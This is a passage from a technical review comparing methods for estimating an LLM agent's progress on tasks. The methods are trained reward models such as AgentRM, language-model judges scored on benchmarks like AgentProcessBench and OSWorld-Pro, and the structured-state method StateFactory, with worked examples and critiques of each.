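| Jericho (text games) | no | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | no | 37.7 | 33.3 |
| Maze | no | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| ToolQuery (looking up information) | no | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| ToolOperation (to-do lists and spreadsheets) | no | 41.6 | 43.9 |

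The overall average, weighted by the number of test tasks, rose from 52.7 to 61.5. Scores improved on five of the six unseen tasks, although some test sets were small. Maze had only 25 tasks, so its 28-point gain represents seven more mazes solved.

AgentRM can also guide the agent during an attempt. In beam search, the agent proposes several next actions for each partial attempt, and at each step the search keeps the five partial attempts that AgentRM scores highest. This raised the average to 63.3 and turned the loss on PDDL into a gain, with a score of 41.4, but the ToolOperation score of 40.6 was slightly lower than for a single attempt.

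AgentRM was trained on data from an 8-billion-parameter agent, but it raised the average score of a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA agent by 12.6 points. It was less reliable with Qwen2.5-14B, whose average rose by 7.2 points but whose score on ToolQuery fell from 80.0 to 48.3.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Xia and colleagues also trained reward models on one environment at a time, and most of these helped agents on the other tasks too. This seems to contradict the results of Shen and colleagues, whose WebShop model had no correlation with progress in AlfWorld, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

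| | Models by Shen and colleagues | AgentRM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 8 billion |
| Training signal | which of two histories has the higher progress label | average final reward after a given point |
| Failures in the training data | mostly random commands | mistakes by a language-model agent |
| Test | correlation with progress at every step | success of the agent it guides |

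The most important difference between reward models and progress estimates is how they are tested. A reward model can improve an agent's results by choosing among attempts even if it is not very accurate. Suppose an agent makes two independent attempts at a task, each with a 50% chance of success, and the reward model picks the successful one 60% of the time when only one succeeds. The success rate rises from 50% to 55%, but the same reward model could be very poor at estimating how far along an attempt is.

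Xia and colleagues ran one test that comes closer to measuring progress. From the six unseen tasks, they took pairs of situations whose progress differed by more than 0.3 according to AgentBoard's hand-written subgoals, and checked whether AgentRM gave the more advanced situation the higher score. It did so for 94.7% of pairs in Maze and 77.0% in BabyAI, but only about 65% in Jericho and PDDL and 57.9% in ToolOperation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. AgentRM's scores therefore carry some information about progress in new tasks, but in half of those tasks it misjudges about a third or more of these fairly easy pairs.

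AgentRM's good choices may also depend more on recognizing competent behavior than on tracking the world state. Xia and colleagues removed the environment's replies from its input in both training and testing, leaving the agent's commands and written reasoning. Its average score with five attempts barely changed, from 61.5 to 61.2, though the score fell by almost seven points in Jericho and ScienceWorld. An estimator that tracks progress needs the replies, because a command to heat a potato looks the same whether or not it works.

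The results are therefore compatible, but the reason for the better transfer is still unclear. AgentRM's size, its more realistic failures or its different training signal could explain it. Training on varied environments also seems to help, since the model trained on three environments did better on most tasks than those trained on one. Neither paper includes the other's test. Scoring AgentRM on RewardPrediction's BlocksWorld and TextWorld attempts, which come from environments outside AgentRM's training data, would show how much of its advantage remains when it has to estimate progress at every step.

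## General language models asked to judge progress

A language-model judge is a general language model that receives the goal, a record of the attempt and a request for a score. It doesn't need training on labeled attempts, whereas trained reward models need thousands of them and often fail in unfamiliar environments.

### Asking for a score from 0 to 100

In March 2026, Shen and colleagues gave a language model the goal and a log of every action and observation so far on RewardPrediction, and asked it to rate progress as a whole number from 0 to 100. At each new step, they gave it the whole log again with the latest action and observation added, but without its earlier scores.

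Shen and colleagues also describe a stateful version, in which the model keeps a running summary of the world state. Their main results table has no separate row for this version, so it does not show what the summary adds. All the judge prompts they print include the full history.

The tests used two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI. Qwen3-14B received two prompts, one to write an analysis before the score and one to answer from intuition. A setting controlled how much reasoning gpt-oss-20b did. The table gives the EPIC distances.

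| Judge | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.395 | 0.542 | 0.403 | 0.466 | 0.316 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.356 | 0.436 | 0.211 | 0.349 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.368 | 0.394 | 0.376 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.324 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
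| Elapsed time | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.540 |

Reasoning helped Qwen3-14B in every environment, most of all in ScienceWorld, where its intuitive scores tracked progress less well than elapsed time did. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium made almost no difference.

In TextWorld and BlocksWorld, gpt-oss-20b did better than every trained reward model, including the ones trained in those environments. In the other three environments, its error was between 0.37 and 0.39, while the reward model trained on all five stayed below 0.29. StateFactory, which runs on gpt-oss-20b, had a slightly lower overall error of 0.297.

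Shen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' written reasoning. At each step, the models infer the probable situation and what the goal requires, in effect rebuilding a belief state from the log, and this improves the scores. It works best in TextWorld, where a quest resembles a checklist, and in BlocksWorld, where a model can reason backwards from the required arrangement. The tracking breaks down in more open-ended environments. Shen and colleagues also describe the scores as "discrete and volatile", meaning that they move in jumps instead of climbing smoothly.

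Jumps alone would not produce errors this large. If a judge scored the six expert steps of the potato task 0, 25, 25, 50, 50 and 100, and scored every step of a six-step random attempt 0, its correlation with the labels would be 0.95. Its distance would be 0.15, well below gpt-oss-20b's 0.37 in AlfWorld.

Some of the remaining error may come from the prompt, which does not define the scale. A judge could reasonably take progress to mean the share of the goal's conditions that the agent has met. Such a judge would have a distance of 0.29 on the same pair of attempts even if it made no mistakes, because the labels instead count steps along the expert's route.

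### Judging individual steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) tests judges on more realistic failures than the random commands in RewardPrediction. It contains 1,000 attempts by five language-model agents at 200 tasks. The tasks come from four older benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that need several facts from Wikipedia), GAIA (research on the web and in files), BFCL (calling software functions over several turns) and τ²-Bench (conversations with customers under a set of rules).

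People labeled each of the agents' 8,509 steps:

- **+1** if the step is correct and clearly advances the task.
- **0** if it is reasonable but has little effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- **−1** if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output or breaking a rule.

These labels measure whether each step is correct, not how close the agent is to the goal. After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. For example, if an agent misreads a flight date and then books a hotel for the wrong night, both steps get −1, even though the booking went through.

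Two annotators labeled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could consult labels from three language models, which might have influenced them, so Fan and colleagues had other annotators relabel 100 of the attempts without the models' labels. The new labels matched the old ones on 84.06% of steps. The three models' labels matched the final ones only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so the annotators had clearly not just copied them.

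Fan and colleagues gave 20 models the complete attempts and asked them to label every step. The best, Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning, matched 81.6% of the human labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning matched 71.0%, and the best open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, matched 68.5%.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a judge that labels every step +1. Such a judge would score about 63%, the share of +1 steps implied by the benchmark's statistics. Eight of the 20 models scored 60% or less.

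### Finding the first error

A supervisor who wants to interrupt an agent needs to know when it first went wrong. The best judge identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of attempts. GPT-5.2 with reasoning did so in 57.5%.

The carry-forward rule helps explain why this is lower than the accuracy on steps. If an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of 12 and never recovers, steps 4 to 12 all get −1. A judge that notices the problem at step 6 gets ten of the twelve labels right but misses the first error.

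Longer attempts make the task harder. On the longest quarter of attempts in each dataset, accuracy on steps fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, and accuracy on the first error fell by 11 to 22 points.

Some of these misses may be disagreements about which step to blame. *AgentAtlas* (2026), which also tests whether models can locate an agent's critical error, found that they were right far more often when answers one step off also counted. The paper suggests that some models pick the observation that reveals an error, while the labels mark the decision that caused it. Fan and colleagues reduce this confusion by telling the judge exactly which messages to label, but a judge can still blame the later step where a mistake becomes obvious.

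### A lean towards approval

Fan and colleagues examined the errors of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking in more detail. Both too often gave +1 to neutral and wrong steps, and the bias was stronger in the Qwen model. Judges tended to miss small factual errors or broken rules in long texts, repeats of failed attempts, and subtle misuse of a tool. They also sometimes rejected a correct step because of a rule that did not exist.

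A more recent model has a similar bias. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark of agents that operate desktop computers through screenshots, so its results apply only partly to text-based agents. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals. For each step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A subgoal is infeasible if, for example, it requires a menu option that does not exist.

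People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 9.7% of cases without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning effort. More reasoning moved the model further from the human rate, although it improved most of its other judgments.

A progress estimator with this bias would keep giving high estimates after an agent had gone wrong or started an impossible task. The random failures in RewardPrediction would show little of this effect.

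### Exploration mistaken for progress or error

Judges labeled neutral steps less accurately than correct or incorrect ones, and when they mislabeled a neutral step, they usually gave it +1. Fan and colleagues think this is because the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later.

Suppose an agent has to find out where a painter's teacher was born. It searches for an old exhibition catalogue and gets a list of names without birthplaces. At that point, nobody can tell whether the list will help or what the agent will do next. If one of the names turns out to be the teacher's, the search was an essential step. If the agent never uses the list, the search was reasonable but contributed nothing. If the agent then repeats the same search in the same words, it is wasting time, which usually deserves −1 under the judge's instructions.

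The judges in AgentProcessBench could see the rest of the attempt but were told to use only the information available at each step. An estimator that runs during an attempt cannot see later steps, so its task is harder. Neutral steps make up only about 5% of the benchmark, so a judge can handle them badly and still score well overall.

In *Agent-Editing World Model* (September 2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues tested how well language models judge an agent's action before seeing its result. They collected 3,000 decisions from web searches, command-line work and software engineering. For each decision, the model saw the history and the proposed action, and had to predict whether the action would prove critical, exploratory (useful for reducing uncertainty) or noisy (unproductive).

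The best general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a macro-F1 score of 59.9%, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3-Pro. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms for each label and gives the three labels equal weight. A model that Sun and colleagues trained to judge progress scored 70.5%. This trained model did worst on web search, where it scored 60.9% and the best general model scored 50.6%.

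DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the labels itself, with the whole attempt in view, which may have given it an advantage over the other general models in these scores. The labels also record what turned out to be useful. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, an action can be sensible when the agent chooses it and still lead nowhere, so even an ideal judge would get some labels wrong. Some training methods instead reward an agent for gaining information, whether or not that brings it closer to the goal.

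### Why weak agents can look good

Judging an agent by its share of correct steps favors agents that give up early. Among the five agents in AgentProcessBench, Qwen3-4B-Instruct completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make many more mistakes.

The carry-forward rule makes this effect larger. Suppose two agents each make a fatal mistake at step 3. If one stops at step 4, half of its steps are correct. If the other continues to step 12 without fixing the mistake, only a sixth of its steps are correct, although both got equally far.

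Failed attempts can also contain many correct steps, which made up 64.3% of the steps in failed BFCL attempts and 47.3% in failed τ²-Bench attempts. A count of correct steps therefore cannot substitute for an estimate of how close the agent is to finishing. First errors in τ²-Bench tended to come late, often when the agent broke a rule or misunderstood a new request from the customer. In HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors came at the first step, often because of a badly formed command or a poor search plan.

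### Choosing the best of eight attempts

Step labels can still help to choose among several attempts at the same task. Fan and colleagues compared four ways to pick one of eight attempts at GAIA tasks:

- take the first attempt that the judge predicts to be successful;
- take the attempt with the most +1 steps;
- take the attempt with the highest share of +1 steps;
- keep the attempts predicted to be successful, then choose among them by their step labels (the two-stage selector).

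The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Judge | Predicted success | Two-stage | Number of +1 steps | Share of +1 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 43.4 | 41.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9 | 50.9 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 54.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

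The original table calls these models generators, but they appear to have judged the same set of attempts, because the paper gives one majority-vote result for all of them and elsewhere calls three of them step evaluators.

For every judge, the two-stage selector did better than predicted success alone, so the step labels add information. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, however, the share of +1 steps worked better than the two-stage selector. Taking the most common answer among the eight attempts, which requires no judge, solved 49.1% of tasks. Only DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview beat that by a clear margin. A perfect selector would have solved 77.4%.

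These percentages are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test had only 53 tasks. If so, Gemini gained one task from the two-stage selector, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking gained four.

Fan and colleagues also tried the two-stage selector without the carry-forward rule, so the judge assessed each step independently. The share of tasks solved fell from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini-3-Flash-Preview as the judge, and from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. It rose by 3.7 points to 52.8% when the judge was DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning. Fan and colleagues conclude that the rule helps when the judge can reliably follow the consequences of an error. A weaker judge that wrongly rejects one step may go on to reject many good ones after it. The results fit this explanation, though the rise for DeepSeek-V3.2 would be only two tasks.

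### Choosing between two actions

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, January 2026) gave judges an easier question. The judge reads the history, descriptions of the available tools and two possible next actions, and picks the better action. Random guessing would be correct half the time. The judge cannot approve both actions, so this format cannot reveal a positive bias.

The benchmark has 984 cases from four tool-use benchmarks. In some, an agent followed a correct attempt partway and then chose a wrong action. In others, an agent worked freely and failed, and a language model found the first mistake and wrote a better action. The table gives four judges' accuracy in percent.

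| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

Li and colleagues trained ToolPRM-GRPO, a four-billion-parameter model, on other cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox. It has the highest average, but only because of its score on BFCL. It averages 76.0% on the other three benchmarks, while the general models each average about 84%. Trained reward models showed a similar pattern on RewardPrediction, where training helped most in familiar environments.

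Strangely, all three general models did worse than guessing on BFCL. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had also helped check the benchmark's labels, so they might have been expected to agree with them. Unlike the judges, the model that wrote the BFCL corrections could see a reference answer and the result of running the commands, which may explain part of the gap.

In one BFCL case, a user asks an agent to copy some files into a folder called "backup_tests", and the judge compares two possible actions. One copies the files straight away, using their full paths. The other only changes the current folder. Copying would fail, even though it looks more useful, because this copy command accepts only files and destinations in the current folder. To compare them correctly, the judge has to apply that rule, track which folder the agent is in, and identify the folder change as necessary even though it has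 no visible benefit.

Li and colleagues also used the judges to choose among eight candidates in GTA and BFCL. Judges with higher benchmark accuracy generally improved the agent's results more, while those below 50% often made the results worse.

### Finished subgoals and steps in between

By September 2026, language models had become good at recognizing finished work. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning effort scored 94.3% (macro-F1) at deciding whether a step completed a subgoal, close to the 97.6% that people scored. It was much weaker at deciding whether a step made progress towards a subgoal, scoring 74.7% compared with 94.1% for people.

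Reasoning helped most with judging completion, raising the score from 67.8% to 94.3%. For progress, the score rose only from 69.5% to 74.7%, and at low effort it dropped to 65.2%. People also agreed less often about progress than about completion. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a new function to a program but introduces a bug, which a judge could reasonably count as progress or not.

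These results suggest asking a judge which subgoals are complete instead of asking for a score from 0 to 100. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses a judge to check an attempt against a list of requirements, and measures progress as the share that the attempt meets. It runs the judge several times and takes the majority verdict to make the result more reliable. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol's estimate of the share of completed subgoals was off by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for people.

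An estimate of this kind still changes only when the agent completes a subgoal. Agents in OSWorld-Pro took an average of 6.2 steps on each subgoal they completed. They spent an average of 18.7 steps on each subgoal they made some progress on but never completed, and for most of that time a supervisor watching the estimate could not tell whether the agent was working steadily or stuck.

The amount of computation is another obstacle to using such a judge during an attempt. GPT-5.6-Sol read each attempt once, after it had ended, and the average input was about 145,000 tokens. The attempts averaged 55 steps, so a stateless judge that reread the growing history after every step would have to process about 28 times as many tokens, unless it could reuse some of its earlier computation.

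## StateFactory: comparing a tracked state with a goal state

A judge that scores progress from 0 to 100 has to work out the situation from the log, decide what the goal requires and turn the gap into a number. In StateFactory, Shen and colleagues separate these jobs. A language model writes the present state and the goal state as structured records, and a fixed formula compares them to compute the score. StateFactory needs no training on progress labels. It is stateful because it carries the record of the present state from step to step.

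### The two records

Both records are lists of objects. Each object has a name and some attributes, and each attribute has a short key, such as "location", and a value. The value has to be a complete sentence, such as "The potato is on countertop 3." In symbols, an object is

e = ⟨d, {(α₁, v₁), …, (α_L, v_L)}⟩

where d is the name, each α is a key and each v is a value. At every step, StateFactory updates the state record ŝ and then the goal record ĝ:

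ŝₜ = f_state(g, ĝₜ₋₁, ŝₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ)

ĝₜ = f_goal(g, ĝₜ₋₁, ŝₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the command that produced the reply oₜ, as in the potato table. Both functions are prompts to a language model, which was gpt-oss-20b in the main tests.

Updating the state takes two prompts. The first has the model extract the task-relevant objects from the latest reply and cite the phrase that supports each entry. An object keeps its old values unless it appears in the reply. The second has the model merge the result with the earlier record, remove outdated versions of a fact and leave out anything of doubtful relevance. This prompt also includes a list of the agent's past commands, but the earlier replies are available only through the record.

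At first, the goal record restates the task sentence as facts that must be true at the moment of success. For "put a hot potato in diningtable", it might contain a potato with the location "The potato is on the dining table" and the temperature "The potato is hot." The model is not allowed to add prerequisites, such as an open microwave, even if the agent needs them. Conditions stay in the record after the agent has met them, and they change mainly by becoming more specific. When the agent first sees a particular potato, "potato" in the goal record becomes "potato 1", a step that Shen and colleagues call anchoring.

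The prompt allows one other change. If the task is to do A and then B, the model may add the conditions for B once A is complete. But the prompt also requires all parts of such a task to be in the record from the start, which conflicts with this. Which instruction the model follows affects the estimate, because the estimate is an average over goal objects. Suppose the only goal object scores 0.9 when the agent finishes A, and the model then adds a second object that scores 0.3. The estimate falls to 0.6, although the agent has just completed half the task.

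### From two records to one number

StateFactory compares texts using a small text embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns each text into a list of 384 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts, written sim, is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones.

For each object in the goal record, the calculation runs as follows:

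1. Take a candidate object from the state record.
2. For each attribute of the goal object, find the candidate's key that is most similar to the goal's key. This lets "heat level" match "temperature", for example.
3. Compute the similarity between the two values under those keys, and average the results over the goal object's attributes. Call this average ψ.
4. Multiply ψ by the similarity between the two objects' names.
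5. Do the same for every other candidate and keep the highest product.

The progress estimate is the mean of these highest products over all K goal objects:

r̂ₜ = (1/K) · Σₖ maxᵢ [ sim(dₖ, dᵢ) · ψ(eₖ, eᵢ) ]

Shen and colleagues compare the multiplication to a soft logic gate, since the score should be low if either the object or its state is wrong. Multiplying does keep the score low when the object is wrong. A partly wrong state lowers the score less because the attributes are averaged, so a hot potato in entirely the wrong place still gets about half the full score.

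The formula allows two goal objects to be matched to the same candidate. If the goal is to put two CDs in a safe, a single CD in the safe could satisfy both entries and bring the estimate close to 1. Anchoring the entries to "cd 1" and "cd 2" helps only a little, because the embeddings of those names are almost identical.

### The potato task worked through

In the table below, the goal record contains one potato with a location and a temperature. The similarities are invented, but the calculation follows StateFactory's formula. After anchoring, the names match exactly, so the name similarity is 1 and the estimate is the average of the two attribute similarities.

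| Step | What the record says about the potato | Location | Temperature | Estimate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on countertop 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 1 | in the agent's hand | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 2 | in the agent's hand | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | in the agent's hand; hot | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 4 | in the agent's hand; hot | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
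| 5 | on the dining table; hot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | on the dining table; hot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Step 6 is the pointless walk to the toaster. The potato doesn't appear in the reply, but it is still recorded as hot and on the table, so the estimate stays at 1.

The estimate stays the same when the agent walks to the microwave or the dining table, because neither trip changes any fact about the potato. It falls slightly at step 1 because, in this example, a potato in a hand is less similar to a potato on a table than a potato on a countertop is.

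In the paired random attempt, the agent never sees a potato. The best candidate might be a drawer with a name similarity of 0.2 and an attribute similarity of 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.10 at every step. The EPIC distance for this pair of attempts would be about 0.14, because the large gap between the two attempts' estimates affects it more than the flat stretches in the expert's estimates. StateFactory's actual distance in AlfWorld is 0.285, so its real records or similarities must often be worse than those in this example.

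### An attribute that nobody has observed

At steps 0 to 2, the agent has no information about the potato's temperature, so the state record has no key for it. The formula has no rule for a missing attribute and uses the closest key, which here is "location", the only one available. It therefore compares "The potato is hot" with "The potato is on countertop 3". Both sentences are about a potato, so their similarity is well above zero. The invented value of 0.50 adds 0.25 to the estimate, even though the agent has done nothing to meet the temperature condition.

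Observing the attribute can make the estimate worse. Suppose the agent examines the potato and learns that it is cold. "The potato is hot" and "The potato is cold" differ by one word and both describe temperature. If their similarity is 0.80, the estimate at step 0 rises from 0.60 to 0.75, although the agent has only confirmed that it still has to heat the potato.

Embedding models have trouble with opposites. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) reports that single words such as "hot" and "cold" often have a high cosine similarity because they belong to the same subject. For whole sentences, *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) generates test cases by changing one element of a sentence's meaning. It negates a verb, replaces a word with its opposite, or swaps two roles, so that "the snake bites the tiger" becomes "the tiger bites the snake".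 The altered sentence shares most of its words with the original, while a true paraphrase may share few, so an embedding model that depends on shared words will rank the altered sentence closer to the original than the paraphrase.

Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on descriptions from StateFactory's records. Each test case had a description, a paraphrase of it and a distractor, which described another object or contradicted the original. The embedding model passed if it placed the description closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 passed only 81% of the time, even though some distractors were as easy as "The table is dirty" for a description of an apple.

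The formula could easily handle a missing attribute differently, either by giving it a similarity of 0 or by ignoring any match between keys whose meanings are too far apart. Opposites are harder to fix because the formula has no other measure of whether two values agree. A language model could check whether one sentence contradicts the other, but this would bring back some of the judging that StateFactory was designed to avoid.

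### What each part contributes

Shen and colleagues repeated the benchmark with simpler state records to find out which parts of the design matter. The table gives the EPIC distances.

| State record | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text from the environment | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Filtered sentences | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
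| Sentences grouped by object | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Objects with separate attributes | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Raw text has an overall distance of 0.57, slightly worse than the 0.540 of elapsed time. Switching from raw text to filtered sentences brings the largest improvement, 0.14. Shen and colleagues attribute this to removing irrelevant detail and say the comparison isolates that effect. However, the raw-text version uses the environment's output directly as the state, while the filtered version also carries facts forward from earlier steps, so the improvement combines the effects of filtering and memory.

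Memory must account for some of the improvement, since filtering cannot recover the potato from the reply at the toaster. But the distance also fell by 0.16 in BlocksWorld, where each reply describes most of the scene and memory should matter least. Separating the effects of memory and filtering would require a version of StateFactory that filters the latest reply but carries nothing forward. The paper does not include one, so the experiment that comes closest to testing a belief state does not measure how much the belief state helps.

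Grouping sentences by object lowered the overall distance by another 0.08. About two thirds of this improvement came from BlocksWorld and most of the rest from TextWorld, while results on AlfWorld got slightly worse. Separating each object's attributes then helped in every environment, most of all in WebShop, where a product's colour, size and price are independent requirements. Shen and colleagues explain that if one embedding represents the whole phrase "blue mug on the table", the mug's colour interferes with the comparison of its location.

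Another test measured how much accuracy StateFactory loses by inferring the goal record from the task sentence. One version instead used the final state of the expert's attempt, which an estimator could not know in advance, as the goal record. This lowered the overall distance only from 0.30 to 0.28, and in TextWorld the inferred goal gave the lower distance, 0.20 against 0.22. Most of the remaining error must therefore come from the state record, the similarity formula or labels that measure something else.

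The choice of embedding model made a larger difference. Overall distances ranged from 0.30 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 0.45 for embedding-gemma-300m, which also had the lowest accuracy on the paraphrase test, at 67%. Among the other four models, higher accuracy on that test did not always go with a lower distance, although Shen and colleagues say that accuracy strictly correlates with performance. All-mpnet-base-v2 passed 76% of the cases with a distance of 0.32, while bge-base-en-v1.5 passed 78% with a distance of 0.33.

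Shen and colleagues chose all-MiniLM-L6-v2 based on this comparison, which used the same benchmark as their reported results. With all-mpnet-base-v2, StateFactory would only have tied with the best language-model judge, and with bge-base-en-v1.5 it would have scored slightly lower.

### The same language model as a judge

StateFactory and the best judge both used gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort, so comparing their overall scores is a fair test of the two methods with one model. Shen and colleagues also ran StateFactory with other models but reported those results separately from the judges', and the comparison looks different when the two sets of results are put side by side.

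| Language model | StateFactory | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.36 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.58 | 0.424 without reasoning, 0.349 with reasoning |

StateFactory has the best result only in the first row. With Qwen3-14B, it does worse than elapsed time and no better than the comparison with raw text. Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family, had a distance of 0.55 in its standard form and 0.41 in its reasoning form.

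More reasoning effort barely helped the judge but reduced StateFactory's error by about a sixth. This is probably because StateFactory gives the model a more demanding task. The model has to follow three long prompts at every step, with detailed rules about which sources it may use, and a mistake in one record becomes part of the input for the next. The judge's mistakes don't carry over, because it rereads the log at each step. Shen and colleagues expect StateFactory to improve further with stronger models. That is plausible, but stronger models could also be used as judges, and the paper includes no test with a larger model in both roles.

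At medium effort, StateFactory leads the judge by 0.08 to 0.10 in AlfWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, but trails it by 0.06 in BlocksWorld and 0.09 in TextWorld. The overall figure weights the five environments equally. Weighting them by their number of pairs would give distances of about 0.304 for StateFactory and 0.341 for the judge, a somewhat larger lead than in the overall figure.

StateFactory's lead in three environments is still notable because it requires no training. In ScienceWorld and WebShop, it is almost level with the reward model trained on all five environments. But its lead depends on the language model and the embedding model, so the results do not show that a structured record is generally better than rereading the history.

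### When progress means moving away from the goal

StateFactory's worst result is in BlocksWorld, with a distance of 0.427. A better language model would not necessarily fix this, because the formula measures how much the current state resembles the goal state, and a state can resemble the goal while still being many moves away.

In one of the benchmark's tasks, the red block must end up on the blue block and the blue block on the orange one. At the start, red is on orange and orange is on blue, so the agent has to take the whole tower apart before it can build the right one. The table follows the expert's eight commands, again with invented similarities. The goal record has two objects, a red block "on the blue block" and a blue block "on the orange block".

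| Step | Command | Red block | Blue block | Estimate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.78 | none |
| 0 | unstack red from orange | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 1 | put down red | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 2 | unstack orange from blue | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 3 | put down orange | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 4 | pick up blue | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
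| 5 | stack blue on orange | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 6 | pick up red | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 7 | stack red on blue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"The red block is on the orange block" is very similar to "The red block is on the blue block", so the starting position already scores 0.78. The expert's first command lowers the estimate, which stays below its starting value until the sixth command.

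The random agent in the same pair only lifts the red block and puts it back, so its estimate keeps returning to 0.78, which is higher than the expert's estimate during the first five commands. These numbers give a distance of about 0.44 for the pair. This is close to StateFactory's reported 0.427 only by coincidence, but the example shows how a perfectly accurate state record can still produce an error of that size.

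The same effect probably explains why raw text did so badly in BlocksWorld. Its distance of 0.88 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.55 or lower, so the text tended to look more like the goal when true progress was lower.

Swapped roles can add to the problem. At the start, the state record also lists the orange block as being on the blue block. This description has the same words as the goal for the blue block, in a different order, so the two might have a similarity of 0.95. If the names "orange block" and "blue block" have a similarity of 0.8, the product is 0.76. The blue block scores only 0.65, so the formula would match the goal to the wrong block and further raise the estimate for the starting position.

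Researchers knew about this weakness of distance-based rewards before anyone applied them to text. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a maze and rewarded it for ending each attempt close to the goal. The agent learned to take a corridor that brought it nearer to the goal but did not lead there, and it failed to reach the goal in all five training runs. Leaving the corridor would first have increased its distance from the goal.

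Their remedy was to run two attempts from the same start and reward each one for ending near the goal and far from where the other ended. This made the corridor less attractive, since both attempts tended to end there, and the agent learned to solve the maze in all five runs. The method corrects training but not the distance measure, so it can't help an estimator that follows a single attempt and has no second one to compare it with.

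Counting the remaining steps would avoid the problem, but it requires a plan as well as a description of the goal. In BlocksWorld, a program with the rules of the game could compute the shortest plan from StateFactory's record. In most environments nobody has a complete set of rules, so a language model would have to estimate the number of steps. StateFactory's ban on prerequisites makes this harder, because the goal record cannot include the requirement that the orange block be clear first. TextWorld goals tend to mention the keys and containers along the way, which may be one reason StateFactory does much better there.

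### Stale facts and copied ones

The extraction prompt instructs the model to keep the last known state of any object missing from the latest reply, "assuming it remains unchanged". This rule solves the problem in the toaster example. The assumption is safe in AlfWorld, where a heated potato stays hot and objects move only if the agent moves them.

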